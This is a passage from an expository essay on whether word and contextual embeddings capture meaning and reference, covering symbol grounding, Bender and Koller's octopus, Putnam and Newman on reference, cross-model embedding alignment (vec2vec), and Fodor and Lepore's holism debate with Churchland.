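Contextual embeddings have reduced the problem of multiple senses the most. Lake and Murphy gave BERT three sentences about a woman and a bank. In the first she only sees it, in the second she swims towards it, and in the third she deposits something there. They then compared the three vectors for "bank" with vectors for four other words, each of which named something the woman sees:

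| Word compared with "bank" | Seeing the bank | Swimming towards it | Making a deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| treasury | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| ATM | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| shore | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| beach | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The vector for "bank" moves towards "shore" in a sentence about swimming and back towards "cash machine" in one about a deposit. The same test with "lead", which can mean the metal or an advantage, worked for BERT but not for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, whose vector stayed closer to the "advantage" sense in every sentence. Lake and Murphy also point out that a vector can shift towards the right sense without fully representing it. The vector for "lead" can move towards "metal" without reflecting that lead is heavy, soft and poisonous.

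Contextual models also take account of word order, so they represent "the dog bit the snake" and "the snake bit the dog" differently. They can therefore treat "not" as more than another word in a sum, but the early models did not learn to do so reliably. In *What BERT Is Not*, Allyson Ettinger (2020) tested BERT on short sentences such as "A robin is a ...". BERT always gave the right category, "bird", a higher probability than a wrong one such as "tree", and it still favored "bird" every time when she inserted "not". Current chatbots rarely make this mistake, but they avoid it through the processing of the whole network. The static vector for "not" that enters the network is still a single list of numbers.

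Context does less to reduce prejudice, because contextual models learn from the same kind of text. The gaps that Chlapanis and colleagues found are in models released this year. Contextual vectors also have a defect that static ones lack. BERT takes text in pairs of sentences and adds a signal to each word's vector to show which sentence the word belongs to. Mickus points out that a trace of this signal remains in the final vectors. In "My dog barks. It's a pooch", the vectors for "dog" and "pooch" differ partly because the words are in different sentences.

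## Can relations among words fix what words refer to?

A word vector records how a word is related to other words, but a word like "dog" also refers to things that are not words. Contextual vectors are no different if the model that computes them has learned only from text. A bigger corpus and a better program would give a fuller record of the relations among words, but even a perfect record might not determine which things the words refer to.

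### Going round the dictionary

The best-known argument that relations among words leave open what the words refer to is in Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each word she looks up leads only to more symbols, which Harnad calls a merry-go-round. An adult who already speaks another language might just manage to learn Chinese this way, since people have deciphered ancient scripts and secret codes. But Harnad thinks they succeeded only because they already had a first language and experience of the world. Someone learning Chinese from the dictionary as her first language would never get beyond the symbols to their meanings. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols can mean anything to a system that can explain them only with more symbols. Harnad's other example of the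 problem is the Chinese room.

Harnad's own solution starts from the senses. To tell two horses apart, we need something like copies of the patterns they cast on our retinas. To identify a horse as a horse, we need to filter those patterns for the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. A name attached to such a filter is connected to horses in a way that does not depend on other words. Once "horse" and "stripes" are connected to the world in this way, a person can learn "zebra" from a definition alone. Harnad suggested that neural networks might learn the filters. Word2vec is a neural network, but it cannot learn such filters because its input is words in text rather than sensory patterns.

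Lewis made a related complaint about how some linguists of the 1960s explained meaning. They translated words into "semantic markers", so that "bachelor" might become a list such as human, male, adult and unmarried. Lewis called the language of these markers Markerese. A person could know the correct Markerese translation of an English sentence without knowing under what conditions the sentence would be true. He remarked that translation into Latin might serve as well, and that helps only people who understand Latin. An embedding table translates English words into lists of 300 numbers, which nobody speaks as a language.

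In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It does well at small talk, and when she describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it can reply that this is a great idea. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and that she has only some sticks, and she asks what to do. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the messages.

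This has turned out to be a poor prediction about language models. Chatbots can give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about bears, sticks and running away. But the argument about reference doesn't depend on the octopus failing, since it could give excellent advice without ever having had anything to do with a bear.

Benzon (2023), in *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)*, makes the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose we replace every word in every text with a coloured dot, always using the same colour for the same word, and train a language model on the dots. This model will work just like an ordinary one, except that we have to write to it in dots. A reader will find no meaning in the dots until somebody puts the words back, as with the Cyc database when code numbers replace its words. Benzon concludes that meaning exists only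 in the heads of readers.

A commenter replied that the dots preserve more than this suggests. "The man rode the horse" is a likelier sentence than "The horse rode the man" because people ride horses, and this difference in frequency survives the recoding, so the dots still form an imperfect map of reality. Benzon can accept much of this, because he distinguishes a word's relations with other words (relationality) from its link to the world (adhesion). Recoding leaves the relations intact, but whether they determine the links remains in dispute.

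### Many assignments fit one pattern

Suppose that we have vectors for three words of an unknown language: (1, 0) for "ro", (0.8, 0.6) for "su" and (0.28, 0.96) for "ti". Somebody tells us that the words stand for red, orange and yellow, in some order. Suppose also that people find orange exactly as similar to red as it is to yellow, and red and yellow much less alike. "Su" must be orange, since its vector is close to both of the others. But "ro" and "ti" can go either way:

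| Pair of words | Cosine | If "ro" is red | If "ro" is yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ro–su | 0.80 | red–orange | yellow–orange |
| su–ti | 0.80 | orange–yellow | orange–red |
| ro–ti | 0.28 | red–yellow | yellow–red |

Both assignments fit perfectly, and no further study of the vectors will decide between them. Without the hint about colours, the words could just as well stand for cold, warm and hot, or for three villages along a road.

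The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928. He was criticising Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Take any words with a relation $R$ among them, and any collection of equally many things. Pair each word $a$ with a thing $f(a)$ in whatever way you like, then define a relation $S$ among the things:

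$$S(f(a),f(b))\ \text{ holds exactly when }\ R(a,b)\ \text{ holds}$$

The things now have the same pattern under $S$ as the words have under $R$. We can do this with things as unrelated as a spoon, the Moon and Napoleon. So if all we know is that the world contains *some* relation with a certain pattern, we know little more than how many things it contains.

One objection to $S$ is that nothing connects a spoon with Napoleon except our having listed them together. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues along these lines that Newman's objection does not apply to language models, because the measure of similarity, cosine, is fixed in advance and people can interpret the relations in the model's space. But choosing cosine only settles which relation among the *words* we are talking about. Somebody or something other than the vectors must settle which relation among the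 *things* it should match, such as similarity of colour. Lewis argued in the 1980s that the world itself helps determine what words stand for, because some properties and relations are more natural than others and so are better candidates. If he was right, $S$ is ruled out without anyone having to exclude it. The mirror image in the colour example would remain, since similarity of colour is a very natural relation.

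The American philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1981 that reference can stay open even when we know in which situations every sentence is true. Take "A cat is on a mat", and give "cat" and "mat" these odd new references:

| Situation | "Cat" refers to | "Mat" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat, and some cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
| Some cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
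| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks |

On the new reading, the sentence is true in the first two situations, because a cherry is on a tree or a cat is on a mat, and false in the third, because no cherry is on a quark. It has the same truth value in each situation as before, yet in the actual world, where there are cherries on trees, "cat" now refers to cherries. Putnam extended this reinterpretation to a whole language. A theory could therefore get the truth conditions of every sentence right and still be absurdly wrong about what the words refer to.

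This looks like a problem for people as much as for machines. One reply is that cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Putnam answered that this only adds more sentences to our theory, and that we can give "cause" a new reference too. Lewis and many others think the causal connection itself fixes the reference of "cat", not our description of it, since cats affect what people say whether or not anybody has a theory about it. If the causal reply works, it works by bringing in something besides relations among words, which Harnad said we need.

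### Words without referents

Reference may matter less than these arguments assume. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes from conceptual role, which is how a speaker's internal states relate to one another. They point out that many meaningful words (for example, "if" and "unicorn") have no discernible referent. They think language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, but that we would have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether it does, because we can't determine this from its training data and objective.

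Relations also matter for words that do refer. Benzon compares "salt" with "NaCl". People learn what salt is mainly by tasting it, but nobody could learn what NaCl is that way, because the term belongs to a theory about atoms and molecules. The two words apply to slightly different things, since the salt we buy contains impurities. He also discusses "charity", which the linguist David Hays defined as someone doing something nice for someone else without thought of reward. No particular sight or sound goes with charity. Benzon thinks the word is linked to the world through the whole pattern its definition describes, not through any single word in the definition.

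These examples show that a speaker may not need a separate connection with things for every word, but they do not show that she could do without any. "Unicorn" means something to us partly because we know what horses and horns are, and to apply Hays's definition we have to recognise people doing things for each other. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) reports that he and his colleagues analysed dictionaries and found that somebody who already understood about 1,000 suitable words could learn all the others from definitions. He calls the understanding of those 1,000 words direct grounding and that of the rest indirect grounding. He argues that congenitally blind people can learn about colours from what others tell them because they have directly grounded enough other words through touch, hearing and movement.

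This result gives Piantadosi and Hill some support. If 1,000 words are enough to define the rest of the dictionary, then relations among words largely fix what most words refer to. With a rich enough set of relations, even fewer words, or none, might need their reference fixed in some other way.

### Rotating one space onto another

The colour puzzle has two solutions because its pattern is symmetrical. If we add a fourth word, for pink, which is close to red and far from yellow, only one assignment fits. Ten words can be paired with ten things in 3,628,800 ways, but when the pattern is irregular, perhaps only one of them fits well. The pattern among 10,000 words is very irregular, so if we had a second structure with nearly the same pattern, we might be able to match the two without any hints.

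Researchers first did this with the vector spaces of two languages. Suppose we already know that some English words and French words are translations of each other. Let $a_i$ be the vector of the $i$-th English word, written as a row of numbers, and $b_i$ the vector of its French partner. We look for the rotation $W$ that brings the English vectors as close as possible to the French ones:

$$W^*=\arg\min_{W^\top W=I}\ \sum_i |a_iW-b_i|^2$$

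The condition $W^\top W=I$ allows only rotations and mirror reflections, which leave all lengths and cosines as they were. Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem, after the innkeeper in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to make them fit the bed. It has an exact solution. Put the English vectors into a table $A$ and the French ones into a table $B$, multiply to get $A^\top B$, and apply singular value decomposition, the technique that also compresses tables of counts. This gives three factors, $U\Sigma V^\top$. The middle factor does all the stretching, so we drop it:

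$$W^*=UV^\top$$

For example, let "dog" be (1, 0), "cat" (0.8, 0.6), "chien" (0, 1) and "chat" (−0.6, 0.8). The solution is a quarter turn anticlockwise, which takes $(x, y)$ to $(−y, x)$. If "cow" is (0.6, −0.8), the same turn takes it to (0.8, 0.6), and we should expect to find "vache" near there, even though nobody told us that "vache" translates "cow".

Søgaard explains that a small number of known pairs, such as the numerals from 1 to 50 or a few dozen loan words, was enough to start building a dictionary in this way. By 2018 several teams had built dictionaries without any known pairs. In one method, a network learns to map the English vectors into the French space, while a second network learns to distinguish the mapped vectors from real French ones. The networks train against each other until the second can no longer distinguish the two sets of vectors.

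The method was fragile. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard found in 2018 that it could perfectly align two English vector spaces made by the same algorithm but failed when the algorithms differed, even though a good linear map between the spaces existed. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, also notes that methods for words can use features specific to vocabularies, such as word frequencies and words that two languages share. Shared words effectively give these methods some known translation pairs.

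Dar's own method shows most clearly how vectors from two models can be matched without paired examples. It works on text embeddings, which represent a whole sentence or passage as one vector. He starts with vectors from two models, each for a different set of sentences, with no sentence in both sets.

1. The program sorts the vectors of each space into clusters and finds the centre of each cluster.
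2. It computes the cosine between every two centres in the first space, $S^A_{ij}$, and does the same in the second, $S^B_{ij}$.
3. It looks for the pairing $\pi$ of centres that makes the two patterns agree best:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

4. It uses the paired centres as landmarks. Each vector gets a description consisting of its cosines with all the landmarks, and vectors from the two spaces with similar descriptions become provisional partners.
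5. It solves the Procrustes problem for these partners, rotates the first space, finds better partners, and repeats.

Step 3 is the colour puzzle on a larger scale. If we count each pair of words once, the two good assignments of the three colours tie for the highest score by this formula, at 1.36, while swapping red with orange scores only 1.09. With enough clusters in an irregular arrangement, a single assignment usually scores highest.

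### Translating between embedding models

Dar was simplifying a more famous method, vec2vec, from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Vec2vec is a network that translates the vectors of one text-embedding model into those of another. The researchers used about a million passages for each model, drawn from questions and Wikipedia answers, and gave no passage to both. They trained the network to produce vectors that a second network could not distinguish from the target model's real ones, to return a vector to where it started when translating it there and back, and to preserve the relations between passages. When they removed the part of the training that enforced the last goal, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91 per cent to zero.

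They tested the translations on 8,192 texts by checking whether each translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same text than to that model's vectors for the other texts. A random guess would pick the right text about once in 8,192 tries.

| From | To | Texts | Right text ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | GTR | Wikipedia questions and answers | 99% |
| E5 | GTR | Wikipedia questions and answers | 82% |
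| Granite | GTR | medical records | 60% |
| GTR | E5 | medical records | 1% |
| Granite | CLIP | Wikipedia questions and answers | 35% |
| GTE | CLIP | Wikipedia questions and answers | 0% |

The first two rows are impressive because the models have different designs and their untranslated vectors have nothing in common. Some of the paper's other perfect scores are less impressive because GTE, E5 and Stella are all based on BERT, and their vectors match almost perfectly without translation. On the medical records, which were unlike anything in vec2vec's training, the average cosine between the translated and correct vectors for GTR and E5 was still 0.82, so a translation can have a high cosine and still be nearly useless. Vectors from the other models were all hard to translate into those of CLIP, which learned from images as well as text.

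Vec2vec's accuracy was 1 per cent with only 10,000 vectors from one of the two models, but 81 per cent with 50,000. For unrelated models, only 3 of 15 training runs succeeded. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs, but a user with no known pairs would need some way to tell which run was best. Dar reports that his simpler method, which uses a single linear map, matches or exceeds vec2vec's results, is far more stable, and needs 60,000 vectors instead of 2 million.

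These results show that Newman's point has limited force in practice. When two models have learned from similar texts, a program can often find the correct pairing of their vectors, among countless possible ones, by comparing only the relations within each model. The results don't establish what two spaces must have in common to have the same meaning.

### Does the match reach the world?

Suppose that Harnad's learner gets a second Chinese dictionary, from another publisher and printed in a different, secret script. With enough patience, she might work out which entries in the two dictionaries correspond, but she still wouldn't know what any of the words refer to.

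Jha and colleagues show how translated vectors can reveal something about the world. They imagine an attacker who has stolen a company's database of vectors and doesn't know which model produced them. She translates the vectors into the space of a model she has, then uses existing tools to turn them back into rough English. For some pairs of models, this revealed some information from up to 80 per cent of a sample of emails from the energy company Enron. One reconstruction mentioned an expense statement where the original had an expense report. But the attacker learns about expenses because the translation connects the stolen vectors with English, which she already understands.

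Søgaard draws a stronger conclusion from bilingual dictionaries. He argues that if language models had learned only how words are related to each other, nobody could have extracted dictionaries from them without known translation pairs. People have done this, so the models must have learned more. The first premise seems wrong. If two people each drew the London Underground without labels, in their own style, the network is irregular enough that we could match the stations using only the connections between them. Similarly, English and French speakers live among much the same things and write about them in similar ways, so the relations among their words are similar. Someone who thinks that vectors contain only relations should therefore expect that dictionaries can be extracted from them.

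The case is stronger when one of the two structures comes from something other than language. In a computer-vision model, dogs affect the vectors through light and a camera. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses evidence that simple linear maps can align the vectors of language models with those of separately trained vision models. It applies this to an updated version of Bender and Koller's octopus and concludes that statistical patterns in text can contain "implicit grounding". *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers some mathematical support. It proves that models trained on different media, such as text and images, will learn the same arrangement of vectors up to a rotation if the media show the same world and training in each medium pairs views of the same situation. The theorem covers a particular family of training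 methods, which does not include those used for ordinary language models.

Even if a rotation exists, it still has to be found, and it may not be unique, as the colours show. The match between text and images is also imperfect in practice. Jha and colleagues translated caption vectors from a text-only model into CLIP's space and used them to search 5,000 photographs. The right photograph was among the top 16 results for 23 per cent of captions, compared with 75 per cent when using CLIP's own caption vectors.

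If the match were perfect, we could connect a text-only model to a camera and have it pick out dogs with hardly any further training. This would show that its vectors had contained enough information to find the referents of its words, but not that the word "dog" had referred to dogs before anyone connected the camera. Similarly, a novelist's description of an invented burglar could happen to fit a real one closely enough to identify him, without having been written about him.

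Søgaard distinguishes weak from strong referential semantics. A system has the weak kind if its words have the right relation to some representation of the world, such as image vectors or recordings of brain activity, and the strong kind if they have that relation to the world itself. He thinks the evidence from alignment supports the weak kind. He adds that models whose spaces match those of other languages or databases more closely also perform better, which suggests that the match is useful. But better training may improve both the match and the performance without one depending on the other.

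### Borrowing reference from other speakers

A pupil who has heard only that Aristotle lived in ancient Greece can ask when Aristotle was born, and her question is about him, even though nothing she knows distinguishes him from thousands of other Greeks. According to Saul Kripke's influential account, the name refers to Aristotle because she got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to those who named him. On this account, what a name refers to does not depend on what its user has stored, so Harnad's learner was looking for reference in the wrong place.

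Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply the idea to language models in *Do Language Models Refer?*. The strings of letters in a model's input have a history, because people wrote them to talk about things, and this history may be enough for the model's words to refer. Putnam gave the example of an ant that happens to trace a line in the sand resembling Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never had anything to do with him. A language model's "Churchill", by contrast, comes from text by people who used the name to talk about him.

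Jumbly Grindrod argues in *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* that critics apply the wrong test when they ask whether a model's internal states are about things in the way that thoughts are. The content of words, unlike that of thoughts, depends on a language that already exists. He draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished people who know the bearer of a name, and so keep its use tied to that bearer, from people who simply take part in the practice of using it. Like the second group, a model might use a name without having met its bearer.

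*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words have literal meanings only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. It also argues that relying on other people's use of a word cannot replace those intentions. On this view, a model that writes "bank" does not intend either the riverside or the financial kind. The paper accepts that the outputs seem meaningful and that people can learn truths from them.

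Søgaard objects that the historical account is too permissive. A model whose training went wrong, so that it learned only that a capital letter tends to follow a full stop, would have the same historical connection with human writers as a successful model. Similarly, two models might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because it has wrongly associated doors with Benny. Their texts have the same history, but the first model seems to understand the sentence better.

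This is a good objection to treating history as sufficient for understanding, but it is less damaging to the claim about reference. A printing press understands nothing, yet the word "Churchill" in a book it prints still refers to Churchill. Mandelkern and Linzen can say that the few words the badly trained model produces also refer, and that whether the model understands them is a separate question. But even if they are right about reference, that would not make the vectors any more important. If "dog" refers to dogs because of how people use it, it does so whatever numbers a program stores for it.

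### Feedback from raters

Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the model's own training a larger role. They distinguish five meanings of grounding: a connection with referents, with the senses and movement, with other words, with partners in communication, and with knowledge. They think the problem is fundamentally about referents. They argue that some language models, particularly those trained further on human feedback, have the right sort of causal history to solve it. Cameras and robot bodies, they hold, are neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting words to referents.

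Feedback could matter because, as Williams pointed out, raters can mark an answer down for being false and not just for being improbable. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a rater corrects it to Canberra, a fact about Australia has changed the model's parameters. The model's connection with Canberra is indirect, since the rater may never have been there and may have looked the answer up, but most people's connection with the city is indirect too.

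Harnad replies in *Vector Grounding?* that what grounds a word directly is the ability to recognise and handle its referents, which no system that deals only in words has. He allows that a robot's words might be grounded if it could get along in the world as we do over a lifetime. He also argues that using vectors in place of symbols makes no difference, because the numbers in a vector are symbols too. Harnad seems to be asking what gives words a meaning *for* the system, while Mollo and Millière are asking what makes its states about one thing and not another. A history of feedback could determine what the model's states are about without giving it any ability to recognise an apple.

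Søgaard finds one consequence of this account absurd. Suppose a language model is already so good at conversation that training on feedback changes none of its parameters. The models before and after training are identical, but on this account only the one that went through the feedback has words that refer. If people then copy both models and put the copies online, the words of some copies will refer and those of others won't, though nobody could tell the copies apart by inspecting them.

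This is odd, but we accept similar cases elsewhere. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to a real one but is not money, because of where it came from. Anyone who thinks that history helps determine what a structure represents must accept that identical structures can represent different things. The example does show that such history cannot explain any difference in how well the two models perform.

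### Søgaard's six positions

Søgaard sorts the debate by whether language models grasp relations among pieces of text, which he calls inferential semantics, and by whether and how their words refer. He finds five positions in the literature and adds his own.

| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, only syntax | No | Searle, Bender and Koller |
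| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, through a match between internal structure and other representations | Søgaard's earlier work |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, through chains of communication | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, through human feedback | Mollo and Millière |
| 6 | Yes | Yes, through both structure and outside causes | Søgaard |

He doubts that the first two positions really differ. Models are too small to memorise their training text, so they have to infer missing words, which requires some record that cars are vehicles. Calling such a record "syntax" is mostly a choice of word. This seems right about the successes of language models, though Searle would insist that the choice matters.

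Two models trained on the same text from different random starting numbers end up different. Søgaard argues that their common history therefore cannot account for everything about them, and that outside causes must be combined with internal structure. Again, this is better evidence about understanding than about reference. Two students can leave the same lecture with very different grasps of "entropy" and still both refer to entropy when they ask questions about it.

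More persuasively, he suggests that the reference of different words may be fixed in different ways, most naturally by structure for colour words and by a chain of communication for proper names. We can infer a lot about which colour "orange" refers to from its position between "red" and "yellow". We can also infer from the position of "Aristotle" among other names that he was probably a philosopher, but the name is his because people gave it to him. Even for colours, though, structure may not be enough on its own, because orange would still be between red and yellow if those two were swapped.

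### "Meaningful"

The objection to language models assumes that people do more than match one set of relations with another. *Meaningful*, a short dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, questions this. Two children read an AI's sentence about boys splashing each other with water. One child thinks the AI understands what water is. The other says it knows only how the word "water" relates to words like "splash" and "wet".

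Two chemists overhear the children, and one remarks that they don't understand water either, because they have never heard of hydrogen and oxygen. A child knows that a clear, shiny look goes with a cold, wet feel and a refreshing taste, but this is only knowledge of relations among her sensations. Two angels then say much the same about the chemists, whose knowledge of atoms falls short of a deeper reality that human language cannot express.

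A reader suggested that a computer knows what a word means if it can do something non-linguistic that goes with the word, such as picking out the right picture. Alexander replied that he had meant the story to argue against this sort of view. He accepts that we can correlate words with pictures, or sensations with chemistry, but denies that any of these is the "Real Thing" in which the others have to be grounded. On his view, Søgaard's weak referential semantics is the only kind anybody has.

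The dialogue is effective against the view that "water" gets its meaning from a sensation of wetness. But the chemist confuses how much the child knows about water with whether she is talking about it. Putnam, to whom Alexander apologises in the piece, imagined a distant planet where the clear liquid in the rivers is a different chemical that looks and tastes the same. A child there who knows no chemistry could have all the same sensations as a child here. Putnam argued that their words would still refer to different liquids, because each child is in contact with a different one. If so, the child in the dialogue refers to H₂O without needing to know any chemistry.

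The same distinction means that the AI's sentence may be about water even though the AI doesn't know what wetness is, since the people who wrote its training text had contact with water and used the word for it. But the child also has her own contact with water. If the boys fill their bucket with clear vinegar, she will find out when it gets in her mouth, whereas a program trained only on text would get that information only if somebody wrote about it.

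## Can two vector spaces hold the same meaning?

If an engineer trains word2vec twice on the same text, starting from different random numbers, the two runs will produce different vectors for "dog". Nobody would say that the word's meaning had changed. Musil (2020), in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, takes the difference as a sign that a single vector has no significance outside its model. But if vectors represent meanings, it must make sense to say that two spaces give a word the same meaning.

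When two spaces are learned from the same text, rotating one onto the other usually brings each word's two vectors close together. Matching the spaces is harder when the texts differ, because the distances between words then differ too. Similarly, no two people have heard and read the same sentences, yet we mostly understand each other when we talk about dogs.

### Sheep and *mouton*

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure pointed out that French speakers use "mouton" for both an animal and its meat, while English speakers call the animal "sheep" and the meat "mutton". He concluded that "mouton" and "sheep" differ in what he called value, because English also has "mutton", which limits what "sheep" covers. On this view, an explanation of the value of "sheep" has to mention the other words that English speakers could have used, so pointing at a sheep is not enough.

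Grindrod and colleagues use Saussure's example to introduce meaning holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many or all other words in the language. Atomists hold that "dog" could mean what it does whatever other words existed, for example because of its connection with dogs. An atomist can also describe Saussure's example, by saying that "mouton" applies to animals and meat and "sheep" only to animals. Musil gives the example of "mammal", which a person could hardly use correctly without knowing words such as "animal" and "bird". But this may only show that we need other words to learn "mammal", not that its meaning depends on them.

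Word vectors fit holism well, since their information lies in their positions relative to one another. Gastaldi (2021), in *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?*, argues that the best account of why they work is Saussure's structuralism, in which each unit of a language is what it is through its differences from the others. In word2vec, "house" and "bungalow" get similar vectors because both follow "my" and "your", while "my" and "your" get similar vectors because both come before "house" and "bungalow". This looks circular, but so do simultaneous equations. Gastaldi borrows a pair from the psychologist Thomas Landauer:

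$$A+2B=8,\qquad A+B=5$$

Neither equation alone gives the value of $A$ or $B$, but together they give $A=2$ and $B=3$.

Gastaldi also tries to explain why differences among words are related to what the words mean. He proposes that people divide up language and experience together, which he calls the structuralist hypothesis. A learner of English who hears no difference between "plead" and "bleed" may start to notice one because people plead in courtrooms and bleed from wounds. In turn, the words "river" and "stream" may teach her to distinguish waters she would otherwise have lumped together. The divisions in language therefore partly reflect divisions in experience, and a program that finds them has also found something of how people divide experience.

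This is a plausible explanation of why word vectors work, but a trace is only evidence of whatever left it, so someone who holds the weak reading of the distributional hypothesis can accept this explanation too. Word2vec also doesn't have to find the units of the language, which Saussure thought was the first task, because writers have already put spaces between the words.

### Does every change spread?

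If the meaning of "dog" depends on its relations to all other words, then someone who learns "labradoodle" changes the meaning of "dog" in her own speech, and with it the meanings of "cat", "pet" and eventually "bank". Since no two people have exactly the same vocabulary, no two people would mean the same thing by any word, and it would be hard to explain how they understand each other. Grindrod and colleagues call this the instability objection. Its best-known advocates are the American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, who made it in a 1992 book.

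Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reject the reply that people can understand each other if their meanings are similar enough. They argue that similarity cannot replace sameness. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A landscape with a tiger in it can look very like one without, and an animal that treats the two alike may be killed. Similarity is also not transitive. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not like explosions.

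These examples are convincing about what a word applies to. If my word "dead" covered people in comas and yours didn't, we would disagree about who needs a doctor. But a holist could say that something else determines what "dead" applies to, such as contact with the world or a chain of earlier speakers, and use similarity only for the rest of what we associate with the word. Two speakers could then talk about the same people even if their vectors for "dead" differed slightly. The drawback is that relations among words would no longer be the whole of meaning.

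Fodor and Lepore also argue that nobody has a standard of similarity. When things are similar, they are similar in some respect, and the dimensions of a vector space are those respects. In a space of faces, for example, one dimension might be the width of the nose. If we replace it with the person's weight, faces that look alike may end up far apart. Somebody has to choose the dimensions and justify the choice.

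The problem is worse when we compare two spaces. In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, you and I agree about Nebraska, except that you think it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension that mine lacks, and they say that similarity across such spaces is undefined. This is true of cosine similarity, which we cannot compute between a list of 300 numbers and a list of 301. We could add a zero to the shorter list, but if the extra dimension measures distance, the zero would mean that I think Nebraska is in Guadalajara, when I have no opinion.

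Part of this argument doesn't apply to word vectors. Grindrod and colleagues point out that Fodor and Lepore had in mind dimensions with their own meanings, such as blueness. In a count table, the columns stand for neighbouring words, and in word2vec the dimensions usually have no meaning that anyone can name, so nobody has to defend a list of basic properties. Engineers still have to choose the number of dimensions, and two words may be close in one space and far apart in another. Grindrod and colleagues treat the number of dimensions as a setting to adjust by testing how well the model performs. That seems reasonable for engineering, but it makes the standard of similarity depend on whoever designs the tests.

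### Churchland's reply

Fodor and Lepore were criticising Paul Churchland, a philosopher who holds that brains represent things as positions in a space of neural activity. In 1998 he replied that the problem of comparing different spaces had a mathematical solution. He relied on work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who had compared artificial neural networks using the distances between points within each network.

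Suppose that one network has two neurons, and that its activity is (0, 0) for a dog, (3, 0) for a wolf and (0, 4) for a shark. Another has three neurons, with activity (1, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (1, 1, 9) for the same animals. We cannot measure the distance between a point in one network and a point in the other, but we can compare the distances inside them:

| Pair | Two-neuron network | Three-neuron network |
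|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 3 | 6 |
| dog–shark | 4 | 8 |
| wolf–shark | 5 | 10 |

Each distance in the larger network is twice the corresponding distance in the smaller one, so the networks arrange the three animals in the same way.

Fodor and Lepore think that this solves the wrong problem. The dimensions in such networks are neurons, and a position records how active each neuron is. In their view, Churchland has shown at most how to say that two networks have similar patterns of activity, and he needs a further argument to show that similar patterns have similar content. He does need one, because, as Newman pointed out, the same pattern of distances can hold among quite different things. But in this example we know which activity goes with which animal, because we showed the animals to both networks. Churchland's reply also refutes the claim that nobody can compare spaces with different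 numbers of dimensions.

### A novel, a short story and an encyclopedia

Grindrod and colleagues take the same approach to word vectors. They distinguish absolute instability, in which the words' positions in a space change, from differential instability, in which the distances between words change. A rotation moves every word but preserves the distances between them, so it produces plenty of absolute instability and no differential instability. They argue that only differential instability matters for communication, and that the question is therefore how much of it occurs when a language changes.

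To find out, they built models from a body of text, added more text, and built the models again. They began with Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only 5,317 different ones. For each word, they counted the neighbours within ten words on either side. Then they added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has just under 1,500 words.

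Stein's novel uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway's story uses it three times. Adding the story to the novel raised the cosine between "know" and "understand" from 0.95231 to 0.95284. The other cosines in the list for "know" changed by tiny amounts, and its nine nearest words and their order stayed the same. The closest neighbours of "glass" changed. The novel uses the word only twice, and its closest neighbours there were "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade". The story, set in a café, uses it five times, and in the combined text its closest neighbours were "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

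For a larger test, they trained word2vec on 372,194 Wikipedia articles, about 143 million words. They then trained it on the same articles together with the whole *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which added about 21 million words. Their published lists of neighbours allow a simple comparison:

| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses in the added text | Neighbours that stayed on the list |
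|---|---|---|---|
| know | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| glass | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| can | very many | very many | 10 of 10 |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |

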